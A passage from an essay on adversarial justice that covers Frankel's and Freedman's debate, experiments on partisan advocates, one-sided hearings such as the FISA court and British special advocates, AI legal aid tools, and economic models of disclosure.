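Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, attacked the theory in *Courts on Trial* (1949), calling it the "fight" theory of justice and contrasting it with a "truth" theory. He said that when lawyers confuse honest witnesses and surprise their opponents, it is like throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. He also worried about what Langbein later called the wealth effect, and he wanted the government to help find evidence that a party could not afford to look for.

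Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, developed Frank's position in a lecture, *The Search for Truth* (1975), which argues that the adversary system "rates truth too low". When two sides flatly contradict each other about whether a driver passed a red light, one of them is wrong, so one of the two lawyers can win only by defeating the truth. The rules forbid him to knowingly use false testimony, but they let him avoid learning too much from his client, make an honest witness look unreliable, and leave out whatever hurts his case. The judge almost never knows what the parties have decided not to present.

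On this view, giving both sides better lawyers could make matters worse. Chief Justice Warren Burger wanted law schools to teach more trial skills and expected courts to certify trial lawyers. Frankel pointed out that the skills on Burger's list began with asking questions and knowing when not to cross-examine. He said much of that art lies in getting a witness to tell the convenient part of the truth and stopping before the rest comes out. He granted that the same techniques expose liars, but they work equally well on honest witnesses.

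Fuller's defenders can answer that a skilled opponent will bring out what the first lawyer left out. Sometimes he will, if he knows or can discover that something is missing and it helps his side. Peter Brett, a law professor who preferred inquisitorial procedure, pointed out that a judge in charge of the inquiry can pursue material that neither party wants to present, which even perfectly matched advocates will never supply. Freedman replies that a judge who is free to pursue every line of inquiry is also free to ignore all but the first promising one, which is Fuller's point again.

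After nine years on the bench, Frankel had come to doubt that a more active judge could make up for a weak advocate. An American trial judge has no investigative file, so if he starts questioning witnesses, he may expose something one side was hiding and never learn what the other side was hiding. He may also pursue an idea that a better-informed lawyer has already checked and abandoned. Charles Wyzanski, the judge whose remark about gladiators the Supreme Court quoted in *Cronic*, had moved in the opposite direction. In one trial of people accused of resisting an officer, he let the jury know he thought the wrong people had been indicted, and the jury could not agree. When the case came before another judge, a defendant was convicted. Wyzanski claimed only that it matters a great deal who the judge is, not that he was right and his colleague wrong.

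Frankel preferred to change what lawyers owe the court. He drafted a rule that would oblige a lawyer, unless a privilege applied, to do three things:

- tell the court and the other side about relevant evidence he did not plan to use
- correct untrue or misleading statements by his client or witnesses
- question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth

The first duty, disclosure, would reduce both concealment and the gap between advocates. A lawyer with no investigator would receive what his opponent's investigator had found, so the rule would help the weaker side most when the stronger side had searched hardest. It might also discourage searching, because a client who knows that his lawyer must hand over bad news has a reason to tell him less and pay for fewer inquiries. Frankel saw some of this, and asked why a client should pay for a lawyer whose loyalties are divided between the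 client and the truth. He admitted that the disclosure duty might be "visionary or outrageous, or both".

David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, went further in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He objected to defenders' frequent comparison of trials to science, where rival researchers attack each other's theories, because a scientist is not supposed to hide results that count against him. He also argued that no good evidence shows adversarial procedure to be better at finding the truth. He thought the system deserved to survive only because no alternative is clearly better and replacing it would be costly, and he did not think this justification strong enough to excuse a lawyer who misleads a court for a client.

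### Freedman's reply

Freedman answers Frankel on two levels. He denies that truth is the only thing at stake. The right to a partisan lawyer also protects the dignity of the accused, including the guilty, and American constitutional law treats it that way. This answers Gideon's complaint that the state had an advocate and he had none, whatever the experiments show, but it doesn't establish how often verdicts are right.

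His other argument does concern accuracy, but across many cases rather than in a single trial. He borrows it from John Mitchell, another law professor. In one community, defence lawyers in narcotics cases kept pointing out that the prosecution relied on the uncorroborated word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug purchases with concealed transmitters and marked money. They also changed their practice after acquittals in other cases where investigators had not looked for fingerprints. Later, a witness tentatively identified a man as a robber, and the prosecution dropped the case because the fingerprints on the cash drawer were not his.

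Some of the four defendants acquitted in the narcotics cases may well have been guilty. A researcher who counted only those verdicts would find that good defence lawyers had reduced accuracy, and would miss the improvement in every later case. For the same reason, laboratory experiments that end with one verdict probably miss part of how advocates help courts find the truth. The effect depends on defence lawyers being good enough, often enough, that the police expect somebody to test their work, even if those lawyers don't match the prosecutor.

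Frankel remarked that historians and doctors do not settle questions by adversarial trial. Freedman replies that they often benefit from something close to it. He recommends that a patient whose doctor favours radical surgery seek a second opinion from a doctor sceptical of surgery, and he describes how a bitter dispute over German industrialists' support for Hitler made historians check their footnotes much more carefully. These examples illustrate the value of opposition well but are a weaker defence of lawyers' methods, because a historian caught suppressing a document is disgraced, while a lawyer may have a duty not to volunteer one.

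### Testing whether a second voice offsets bias

In the early 1970s a group at the University of North Carolina began to test these claims by experiment. It included the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and the graduate student Allan Lind. In 1972 they tried to reproduce Fuller's lone investigator. They first showed some of the people deciding a case similar cases that had come out one way, to give them an expectation about the answer. Everyone then heard evidence about whether a man had acted lawfully in defending himself. In the adversarial version two people presented the opposing sides, and in the other one person presented everything.

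The prior expectation had less influence on people who heard two opposed presenters. The researchers concluded that adversarial presentation counteracts a judge's bias, as Fuller had said.

Mirjan Damaška and Brett both criticised the design severely. One serious problem is that the judges listened passively in both versions. Fuller's argument is about what happens to someone who has to direct an inquiry and needs a theory to do so, but nobody in the experiment directed an inquiry. The result may therefore show only that people attend better to opposing evidence when a separate speaker delivers it. Freedman, who had every reason to like the conclusion, says the criticisms destroy the study's usefulness, though they do not refute Fuller.

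### Which side searches harder

The next experiment studied lawyers rather than the judge. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested the claim that partisan lawyers bring out more of the facts. They took their wording of the claim from Freedman, who wrote in 1970 that a skilled advocate on each side makes it most likely that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out".

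The subjects were 104 first-year law students, who came in two at a time and sat in separate cubicles. They read about two friends, Adams and Zemp, who had begun to gamble heavily together. In a tavern Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than he needed.

Each student investigated by buying facts from the experimenter in five rounds. Facts cost points, each one cost more than the last, and the students believed that the points they had left would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experimenters varied three things:

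- **The student's own role.** Half were partisans, who represented one man and expected to earn more if he won. The other half had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.
- **The opponent's role.** Each student believed that the opponent was either a partisan or working for the court.
- **The evidence.** Of the facts a student bought, 25, 50 or 75 per cent favoured his side.

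Partisans bought about as many facts as the students working for the court when the evidence was balanced or favourable. They bought significantly more only when three-quarters of what they found was against them, averaging about 26 facts compared with about 20.

They were much more selective about what they passed on. Partisans held back almost everything that hurt their side, while the students working for the court reported nearly the same mixture they had found. To see what a judge would receive, Lind and colleagues combined the presentations of two students at a time:

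| Who presented the evidence | Found 50–50 | Found 25–75 | Found 75–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students working for the court | 50–50 | 25–75 | |
| Two opposed partisans | about 50–50 | about 36–64 | |
| One partisan and one student working for the court (partisan's share first) | 60–40 | about 33–67 | 88–12 |

Two partisans with a lopsided case made it look closer than it was, because the student with the worse evidence bought more facts. He bought 27.5 on average, and a quarter of them, about 7, helped his side. A student with the better evidence bought only 17, of which three-quarters, about 13, helped. If each presents only the helpful facts, the judge hears 7 on one side and 13 on the other, or roughly 35–65. If both had bought 20, the judge would have heard 5 against 15, the same 25–75 split that the investigation turned up.

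Whether the disadvantaged side's extra work improves accuracy depends on why the early evidence was lopsided. If it was lopsided by chance, for example because the police happened to speak first to three friends of the victim, the extra work corrects a bad sample. Lind and colleagues saw this as a possible strength of adversarial procedure. If the evidence is lopsided because one side is in the right, the extra work makes a clear case look doubtful, as they acknowledged in a footnote. A judge could allow for this if he knew how hard each side had searched, but advocates have no reason to tell him.

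Pairing one partisan investigator with one neutral investigator tilted the evidence about ten percentage points towards the partisan's side, whichever side it had originally favoured. The researchers compared this pairing to German criminal procedure, where the defence lawyer represents the accused but the prosecutor is less partisan than in America. A country that wants to protect defendants might choose that tilt deliberately. The tilt also roughly measures the effect of having a committed advocate on only one side. However, the other investigator in this experiment was honest and competent, and a poor defendant without a lawyer has no such person collecting facts for the court.

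### What the 1973 results do for each side of the argument

Freedman later used these results to defend the adversary system, while cautioning that they prove nothing about which system is best. He rightly emphasises that partisans with bad evidence were more diligent. But pairs of partisans did not present the judge with more distinct facts than other pairs did. Every combination averaged between 18 and 20 facts, and the differences were not statistically reliable. This counts against the claim about ferreting out all the facts, since the partisans' additional purchases changed the balance of the evidence presented without noticeably increasing the amount.

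He also reads one surprising result too generously. Partisans passed on somewhat more unfavourable evidence when they thought their opponent was a partisan too, and Freedman takes this as a sign that having an opponent encourages candour. Lind and colleagues suggested instead that the students who most wanted to win might have mistaken unfavourable facts for favourable ones, which would mean that competition made them worse at judging their own case. In support, they found that students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their side also tended to pass on more unfavourable evidence, with a correlation of −0.60 between that estimate and the measure of slanting.

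Dan Simon and colleagues studied that kind of distortion in *The Adversarial Mindset* (2020). People assigned to one side of a dispute came to see the evidence and the merits in that side's favour. They had not chosen their side, so the assignment itself must have changed their view. This complicates Fuller's remedy for the judge who settles on a theory too early, because a partisan lawyer receives his theory on the first day. An opponent may protect the judge from the lawyer's mistake but will not protect the lawyer, who can stop looking for a witness he wrongly thinks he doesn't need or advise his client to refuse a good settlement.

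Conviction may also make an advocate more persuasive, and no less so when he is wrong. A judge who hears sincere and confident accounts from two equally capable lawyers can therefore learn very little from their sincerity.

### Hearing one side and knowing it

A judge who hears from only one capable advocate might still decide well if he allowed for what he had not heard. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky tested this in 1996, in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*. They gave people the background facts of legal disputes, then the arguments of one side, the other or both, and asked them to predict the verdict of a jury that had heard both sides.

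Participants who read only one side's arguments knew that the other side's were missing, and could have worked out many of them from the background facts. Their predictions still moved clearly towards the side they had heard. They were more confident and less accurate than participants who had read both sides. Prompting participants to consider how strong the other side's case was reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

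This is probably the most useful of the experiments for judging the effect of a missing advocate. It shows that warning the judge is not enough. A one-sided story is more coherent because nobody has pointed out the difficulties, and people seem to treat that coherence as a reason for confidence. A judge who hears only one side is wrong more often and more confident, so he is worse calibrated.

Merely prompting people to think about the other side helped somewhat, so a mediocre lawyer who states the obvious counter-arguments should help too. Having a passable opponent instead of none may matter much more than having an excellent opponent instead of a passable one. However, the experiment did not compare advocates of different quality, and a passable lawyer can't raise a counter-argument that depends on a fact he never discovered.

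In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared how often a hidden fact came out when the opposing parties did the questioning and when the judge did. Adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had some clue to the fact, but judge-led questioning did better when only the party hiding the fact knew anything about it.

The result fits what happened to John Brady, whose lawyer could not ask about a confession because he did not know it existed. When only one side has the decisive fact, giving the other side access to the file should improve accuracy more than giving it a better cross-examiner.

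### From students to courts

The students in these experiments risked a few dollars or nothing, and had no client. Real lawyers have more experience and more at stake. Experience might make a lawyer better at seeing the weaknesses of his case, but a fee that depends on winning gives him a reason to overlook them. A short written dispute also leaves out cross-examination and jury deliberation. Jurors who argue with one another for hours may notice a gap that a person reading alone would miss.

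The 1973 experiment was less like a trial than its name for the subjects, "attorneys", suggests. Some of their opponents did not exist, so the researchers had to put the pairs together afterwards. No student could respond to what the other side had found, and every fact they could buy was true, so there was no lying witness to expose. Nobody decided the case, so the results concern the evidence that would have reached a judge and do not directly show whether he would have decided correctly.

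But the experiments could separate a lawyer's ability from the strength of the case, which court records rarely can. The researchers assigned people to roles at random and held the underlying dispute constant, so the better lawyers could not have picked the stronger cases. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that an effect exists and of its direction, but not of its size in a real courtroom.

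The experiments also left out the inequality that worried Frank. Lind and colleagues charged both sides the same price for facts, so the student with the worse evidence could afford to buy more of them, which a poor defendant usually can't. Suppose a quarter of the facts favor the defendant, and he can buy only 10 where the students in his position bought 27.5 on average, while his opponent still buys 17. If each side presents only the facts that help it, he will have two or three against about 13, and the judge will hear roughly 16% of the facts in his favor instead of 25%. A rich party with the same bad evidence could buy 60 facts, present the 15 that helped, and appear to have the better case. The purchases of 10 and 60 facts are invented, and the calculation assumes that the proportion of helpful facts stays the same however long a party searches. One could test these predictions by repeating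 the 1973 experiment with different prices for the two sides and a judge at the end.

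## Hearings with one side missing, 1978 to 2026

In the 1973 experiment, even the weaker side had somebody looking for evidence, but courts decide many cases in which one side has nobody doing that. Sometimes the law keeps one side away on purpose, as when police ask for a search warrant, because a suspect who knew about the search could empty the house first. In other cases a party comes to court but has no lawyer. Often the person being sued never comes, so the court enters a default judgment, a ruling for the other side. Lawyers use the term *ex parte* for a hearing at which only one side is present or heard.

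A warning does not fully correct a judge's trust in a one-sided case, as Brenner, Koehler and Tversky found, so legal systems have looked for substitutes. They make the one lawyer present disclose facts that hurt his own client, ask the judge to do more of the questioning, or appoint somebody to argue for the absent side.

### Search warrants and the duty of candour

To get a warrant, a police officer swears a written statement of the facts, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause (a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime). In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley examined electronic warrant applications in Utah. Judges approved more than 98 per cent of them, and the median review took about three minutes.

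If a search under an ordinary warrant leads to a prosecution, the defence lawyer can later read the officer's statement and attack it. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can get a hearing if he makes a substantial showing that the officer lied, or was reckless about the truth, on a point the warrant depended on. An officer who expects a hostile reader has a reason to be careful, much like the narcotics police in Freedman's example. But this does little for people whose homes the police search without finding anything, because they rarely face charges.

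The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d), which the Nebraska Judicial Branch adopted in the same words, requires a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding to tell the judge all the material facts he knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". In an ordinary trial, he could leave most of them for his opponent to find. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that with no opponent, the judge depends entirely on the lawyer who appears.

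This is close to the disclosure duty that Frankel proposed for every trial and half expected people to find outrageous. It is already the rule when one side is absent. Its weakness is that it covers only what the lawyer knows. He gets his facts from a client or an investigator, and if either holds something back, he can fully obey the rule and still mislead the judge.

### The surveillance court and its approval rate

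The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-documented example of a court that regularly hears only one side. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, after discovering that the government had spied on Americans because of their political views. When the government wants to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, it must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, but it does not notify the target.

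Most targets never find out, so there is rarely a later challenge of the kind that keeps ordinary warrants in check. Even when the government uses the evidence to prosecute someone, the defendant does not normally see the application. In 2014 a trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show one to defence lawyers who had security clearance, but an appeals court reversed her in *United States v. Daoud*. Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the result but pointed out that a defendant can hardly show that an application contains a falsehood if he has never read it.

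Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because it approves almost everything. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, all of which the court approved, eight of them with changes. The same report also gives figures from the courts' own administrative office, which counts applications as the government first proposed them. They include physical searches as well as wiretaps:

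| Outcome of the 257 applications proposed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 |
| Modified | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 |
| Denied in full | 3 |

The two counts differ because the government must submit a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. The court raises questions, and the government then revises or withdraws the draft. About 39 per cent of proposals ended differently from how they began, which suggests the court does not approve proposals automatically, although some changes may have been minor.

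Neither figure measures accuracy. Suppose the government files 250 applications and the court approves them all. If 245 deserved approval, the court was right 98 per cent of the time. If only 150 did, it was right 60 per cent of the time. The approval rate is 100 per cent in both cases, whether the government was careful and filed only strong applications or was careless and made mistakes the judges could not see. Somebody has to compare the applications with the facts to find out which happened.

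### What the Inspector General found

The Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, made that comparison for Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of being a Russian agent. The court approved surveillance of Page in October 2016 and renewed it three times. Horowitz found 17 "inaccuracies and omissions" in the four applications, as CBS News reported.

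A particularly good example of what an opponent would have added is Page's history with the CIA, which the applications omitted. He had been an approved contact for several years and had told the agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, which made some of those dealings look much less suspicious. A Justice Department lawyer asked the FBI about this before the first application and got a misleading answer. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source, and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so. The Justice Department eventually conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two applications.

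The duty of candour failed here because the lawyer who owed it never received the facts. Page knew them and could have told anyone who represented him.

Horowitz then checked whether the problem was more general. Under the FBI's Woods Procedures, an agent keeps a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes them as an internal process meant to make up for the lack of a traditional adversarial one. Horowitz's office, DOJ OIG, sampled 29 applications. The FBI could not find the file for four, and each of the other 25 contained apparent errors or facts that the file did not properly support. In its final report in 2021, the office also criticized some FBI field personnel for playing down the importance of following the procedures.

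It is less clear how much these errors mattered. Of 209 errors in the 29 applications, the Justice Department considered four material, according to The Washington Post. A Lawfare analysis called the final report much less alarming than its summary because the errors were not of a type that could plausibly have misled the court. That is a fair reading of the 209 errors, but the department was judging the importance of errors in applications its own lawyers had presented. Also, comparing an application with its supporting file works well for catching wrong dates but poorly for finding omissions, which were the worse problem in Page's case.

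Nobody knows how many other applications left out something as important. Horowitz's staff chose Page's case because it was already controversial, and they examined it far more thoroughly than the sampled ones, so they would have found more problems there even if the others were just as flawed.

### Outside lawyers in the surveillance court

In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much surveillance the court had approved in secret, Congress required it to appoint an outside *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. The amicus is a lawyer or other expert with security clearance. The court may also appoint one in other cases.

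An amicus is useful when the judge's difficulty is legal. In 2024, the court had the government and court-appointed amici argue two questions, later summarised by ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One was whether new limits on FBI searches applied to information the government had collected earlier. The other was whether the rules for using intelligence to vet foreign travellers were constitutional. Both sides could work from the same texts, and neither needed to know anything about a particular target.

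An amicus would probably not have helped Page. He had no way to speak to one, and a lawyer reading the application would have seen only what the FBI put in it. Congress responded to that problem in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). For applications to wiretap Americans (strictly, "United States persons", which includes permanent residents), the Act now requires the following:

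- The court's presiding judge must designate a lawyer to write an analysis of the evidence and of any material weaknesses, and to recommend approval, denial or changes.
- The government must swear to its facts and include information that it knows might undermine its case.
- The applicant must certify that the government's lawyers have been told everything that might reasonably call the application's accuracy into question.

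The last two requirements would have helped Page more than the first. They extend the duty of candour from the lawyer to the investigators, who have the information, and the Act backs this with up to ten years in prison for lying to the court. The designated lawyer can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow or that a source sounds unreliable, but the Act doesn't give him a client or investigators.

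Congress also limited the amicus to the specific issues the court identifies, so a problem the judge has not noticed may go unargued. An amendment in the Congressional Record (2024) would have expanded the court's duty to appoint amici, but the Act passed without it.

Appeals are also one-sided, because the government can appeal if it loses but nobody can appeal if it wins. Mistakes in the government's favour are therefore much less likely to reach a higher court than mistakes against it. Some reformers want to let amici appeal. In *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could allow this, because the Constitution requires an appellant to have suffered an injury of their own and an amicus has suffered none.

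The law changed again on 12 June 2026, when Section 702 lapsed after Congress failed to extend it. That section, added in 2008, had let the court approve a programme of surveillance of foreigners abroad for a year at a time without ruling on each target. The 2024 Act had made it normal practice to appoint an amicus in those yearly reviews. Surveillance under existing orders continues. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the current approval probably runs until 17 March 2027, and Congress had still not restored the law in early December. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government will generally need individual orders after that, which the court hears ex parte. The lapse did not remove the rules on designated lawyers and sworn facts for those individual wiretaps, which are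 in a different part of the statute.

The court can detect government wrongdoing even though no party opposes the government. Homeland Security News Wire reports that an unpublished ruling criticised intelligence agencies for using filtering tools to retrieve Americans' messages without recording this as a search (*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, 2026). The government had to declassify the opinion by September and missed the deadline (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). Until the opinion is published, outsiders cannot tell how the judges learned of the practice.

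### British special advocates

Britain gives the absent person an advocate but restricts contact between them. The system began with a 1997 statute on deportation cases involving national security. The person and his ordinary lawyers see only the open part of the government's evidence. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, also sees the secret part and argues for the person's interests in hearings that the person and his lawyers cannot attend. Parliament extended such hearings to ordinary civil claims in 2013.

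A special advocate, unlike an American amicus, opposes the government throughout the case and may challenge any of its secret evidence. This has sometimes worked very well. In 2006 a barrister acting as special advocate in two appeals noticed that the government's secret evidence in one contradicted its secret evidence in the other about who had used a particular false passport. A lawyer without access to the secret evidence could not have found the contradiction, and a judge hearing only one of the appeals would have had no reason to suspect it.

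Once a special advocate has read the secret material, he needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person he represents. The government hears about any request and can object, so asking also shows the opponent what he is thinking. Lord Bingham, then the senior judge in the House of Lords, compared the task to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". Special advocates have also complained that they have no practical way to call their own evidence.

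Suppose a secret report contains an allegation that a man attended a training camp in a certain month. The special advocate can question the source's reliability, but nobody can ask the man whether he was somewhere else that month, such as in hospital. The European Court of Human Rights used a similar example in *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009). It held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if the sources remain secret. Telling him the place and the dates could be enough. Later that year the House of Lords applied the same principle to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements without a trial.

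The special advocates are often as good as the government's barristers, though the European Court did not consider whether they were. Their weakness is that they have no client who can explain the evidence. More skill would help them only a little, whereas giving the accused person a short summary of the allegation might allow that person to provide an alibi.

### Lawyers appointed to defend a judgment

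The U.S. Supreme Court appoints opponents in much easier conditions. Occasionally a party that won in the lower court, usually the government, decides it should have lost. Both parties then want the Supreme Court to reverse the lower court's ruling, so neither defends it. The Court usually invites an experienced private lawyer to defend it instead.

Tarahrick Terry, who was serving a long sentence for a small amount of crack cocaine, asked for a shorter sentence under a 2018 law. The government opposed him in the lower courts but agreed with him after the change of administration in 2021. The Supreme Court appointed Adam Mortara to defend the lower court's ruling against Terry, and in *Terry v. United States* (2021) all nine justices accepted Mortara's conclusion. If the Court had accepted the parties' shared position, it would have adopted a reading of the statute that none of its members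 thought correct. Appointed lawyers sometimes lose, as Paul Cassell did by seven votes to two when he defended a ruling that undermined the *Miranda* warnings in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000).

Unanimity doesn't prove that the Court was right about Terry, and the justices might have reached the same answer by reading the statute themselves. But in these cases the appointed lawyer comes closest to fully replacing a missing advocate. He is highly skilled and has the full record, and because the dispute is about law, he doesn't need a client to supply facts. The surveillance court's amici have a similar advantage on legal questions but not on factual ones.

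### A party without a lawyer

Michael Turner was present when a South Carolina judge sentenced him to a year in jail for civil contempt because he was $5,728.76 behind on child support. Holding him in contempt was lawful only if he was able to pay. Neither Turner nor Rebecca Rogers, the child's mother, had a lawyer. Turner told the judge that he had been using drugs and had then broken his back. The judge did not ask about his finances and left blank the part of the order about his ability to pay.

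In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Turner had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the hearing had still violated his rights. It described four safeguards that could together take a lawyer's place:

1. notice that ability to pay is the critical issue
2. a form that collects the relevant financial information
3. a chance at the hearing to answer questions about it
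4. an express finding by the judge that the person can pay

Unusually, the Court cited equality between the parties as a reason not to require a lawyer for Turner. Rogers had none either, so giving one to Turner alone would create an "asymmetry of representation" and might make the hearing "less fair overall". The Court did not decide whether a lawyer is required when the money is owed to the government, which is likely to have one, or when the case is unusually complex.

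The safeguards partly answer Agmon's objection to matching two badly represented parties. Turner's case depended on one fact that he himself knew, and a form could have got it from him. A form would have been much less useful to Steel and Morris against McDonald's, or to Gideon, who needed someone to find out what a hostile witness was hiding.

The result then depends on whether judges ask questions. In *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022), Anna Carpenter, Colleen Shanahan, Jessica Steinberg and Alyx Mark studied hearings in courts where most people have no lawyer. Reformers had been urging judges to simplify procedure and help people present their cases, but the judges in the study had mostly kept the legal complexity and tightly controlled what evidence people could present. They were more active than the traditional passive judge, but this kind of activity speeds up a hearing without necessarily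 bringing out more facts. It resembles the way Gideon's trial judge cut off his question about the open door.

### Defendants who never appear

Courts most often hear from only one side in debt collection cases. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that, where data were available, more than 70 per cent of these lawsuits over the previous decade had ended in default judgments. The plaintiff is often a company that bought the debt cheaply from the original lender.

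If the defendant does not answer, the court generally treats the plaintiff's factual claims as admitted, so a legal presumption replaces the missing advocate. This is sensible when people stay away because they owe the money and have nothing to dispute, which is probably common, but not when they never received the papers. In 2009 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, went to court over about 100,000 default judgments, alleging that a firm hired to deliver the lawsuits had often not delivered them. As with the surveillance court's approvals, a high rate of default judgments is compatible with very accurate or very inaccurate decisions.

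One remedy is to require better evidence before a judgment. Since 2014, New York's courts have demanded sworn statements tracing a purchased debt back to the original lender, so a company can't win with only a name and an amount on a spreadsheet. However, all the documents still come from the plaintiff, so the court has the same problem as an auditor with a Woods file. If the defendant paid the debt years ago and the lender never recorded the payment, the paperwork will look fine. Only the defendant can produce the receipt, and he will only do that if he knows about the case and understands that he has to respond.

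### Can AI tools replace the missing lawyer?

A chatbot can explain a summons and draft an answer at almost no cost, so it might help many of the people who now default. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weak. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, found that AI tools made upper-level law students considerably faster at most of the tasks and often improved their work. But a tenant facing eviction may lack a law student's ability to recognise a bad legal argument, and the study did not measure what happens in court.

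The evidence that the tools can do harm is better. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with material that AI systems made up, mostly citations to cases that do not exist. A large share of its many hundreds of decisions involve people without lawyers. The database cannot show how often AI help goes wrong, because a judge has no reason to mention a chatbot that drafted a good filing. Press stories about people who won with ChatGPT have the opposite bias. A useful study would randomly offer a tool to some people who have just been sued and compare how the two groups' cases end, as researchers have done with legal aid.

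The other substitutes suggest where such a tool is most likely to help. In a debt case, even a mediocre tool could produce a plain answer, "I already paid this," with the receipt attached, and that could prevent a wrong judgment. Such an answer serves the same purpose as the form in *Turner*. A tool cannot help with evidence that only the other side has, and debt collectors can use the same technology to file more lawsuits.

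## Economic models of rival advocates, 1986 to 2026

Most economic models of advocacy assume that all evidence is "hard", meaning that an advocate can withhold it but can't fake it. If nobody forges receipts, for example, a debtor can withhold the receipt for a debt he paid but can't produce one for a debt he never paid. This assumption is false of many real trials, but it lets economists work out exactly what a judge can learn from people who only want to win.

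### Silence as bad news

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that one party can be enough if the judge is suspicious in the right way.

Suppose a man sues over damage to his car. The judge knows he has a repair bill, which could be for any multiple of $100 up to $1,000. If it is for $1,000, he will show it. A judge who sees no bill can therefore rule out $1,000, so a man whose bill is for $900 should show it too, or the judge will assume it is smaller. The same reasoning applies to every amount down to $200. Only a man whose bill is for $100 loses nothing by staying silent, so the judge should award $100 to anyone who shows no bill. The judge therefore learns the amount of the bill without hearing from the defendant.

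The argument needs several assumptions:

- The party cannot forge evidence, and showing it costs nothing.
- The judge knows that the party has the evidence.
- The judge knows what to ask for and which way the party's interests run.
- The judge treats silence as bad news, and the party expects this.

Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that a less sophisticated judge learns only what somebody shows him. An opponent is therefore much more useful to him. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, any fact that hurts one helps the other, who will present it. Competition can then make up for the judge's lack of scepticism and even his ignorance of the subject. But it fails when both parties want to hide the same thing, as when two brothers fighting over their father's estate both keep quiet about a sister.

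The participants in Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's experiment resembled the less sophisticated judge. If real judges are like them, they need to hear from an opposing advocate, who needs the facts more than skill. A mediocre lawyer can fill that role if he has the whole file, but skill can't make up for never having seen it. In Milgrom and Roberts's model and most later ones, the informed parties have identical information, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*.

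Theorists are still extending the one-party result. In Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2026), a party investigates in secret and can misreport what she finds only to a limited extent. The person she reports to is as sceptical as possible and learns everything she discovered, but not what she never looked for.

### When one side rarely finds proof

A party's silence is harder to interpret when the judge can't tell whether the party is hiding evidence or has none. The invented example below shows how much this matters when one side is worse at finding evidence.

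Of 1,000 defendants, 500 are guilty and 500 innocent. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecution finds proof of guilt with probability *p*. If he is innocent, the defence finds proof of innocence with probability *d*. Nobody can fake proof, so a judge who sees proof always decides correctly. Proof settles a fraction *p*/2 + *d*/2 of all cases.

In the remaining cases neither side shows anything. Guilty defendants in this silent group make up (1 − *p*)/2 of all cases and innocent ones make up (1 − *d*)/2. A judge who knows *p* and *d* should decide in favour of the larger of these two groups, which belongs to the side that finds proof less often. Adding the larger group to the cases settled by proof gives:

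accuracy = (1 + the larger of *p* and *d*) / 2

The table keeps *p* at 0.8 and varies the defence and the judge's rule.

| Chance that the defence finds proof | What the judge does on silence | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.2 | Acquits | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 0 | Acquits | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.2 | Tosses a coin, wrongly believing it is 0.8 | 200 | 50 | 75% |
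| 0.2 | Convicts | 400 | 0 | 60% |

Accuracy is the same in the first three rows, although the defence ranges from excellent to absent. When both sides are equally good, the silent cases contain 100 guilty and 100 innocent defendants, and the judge gets 100 of them wrong whatever he does. When the defence is weak, the silent cases contain 100 guilty and 400 innocent defendants. A judge who knows this acquits all 500, and his only errors are the 100 false acquittals.

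In the last two rows, the judge doesn't know how unequal the advocates are. He convicts 200 innocent people if he assumes that they are equal, and 400 if he treats silence as guilt. In this example, he needs to know how unequal the advocates are, but they don't have to be equal.

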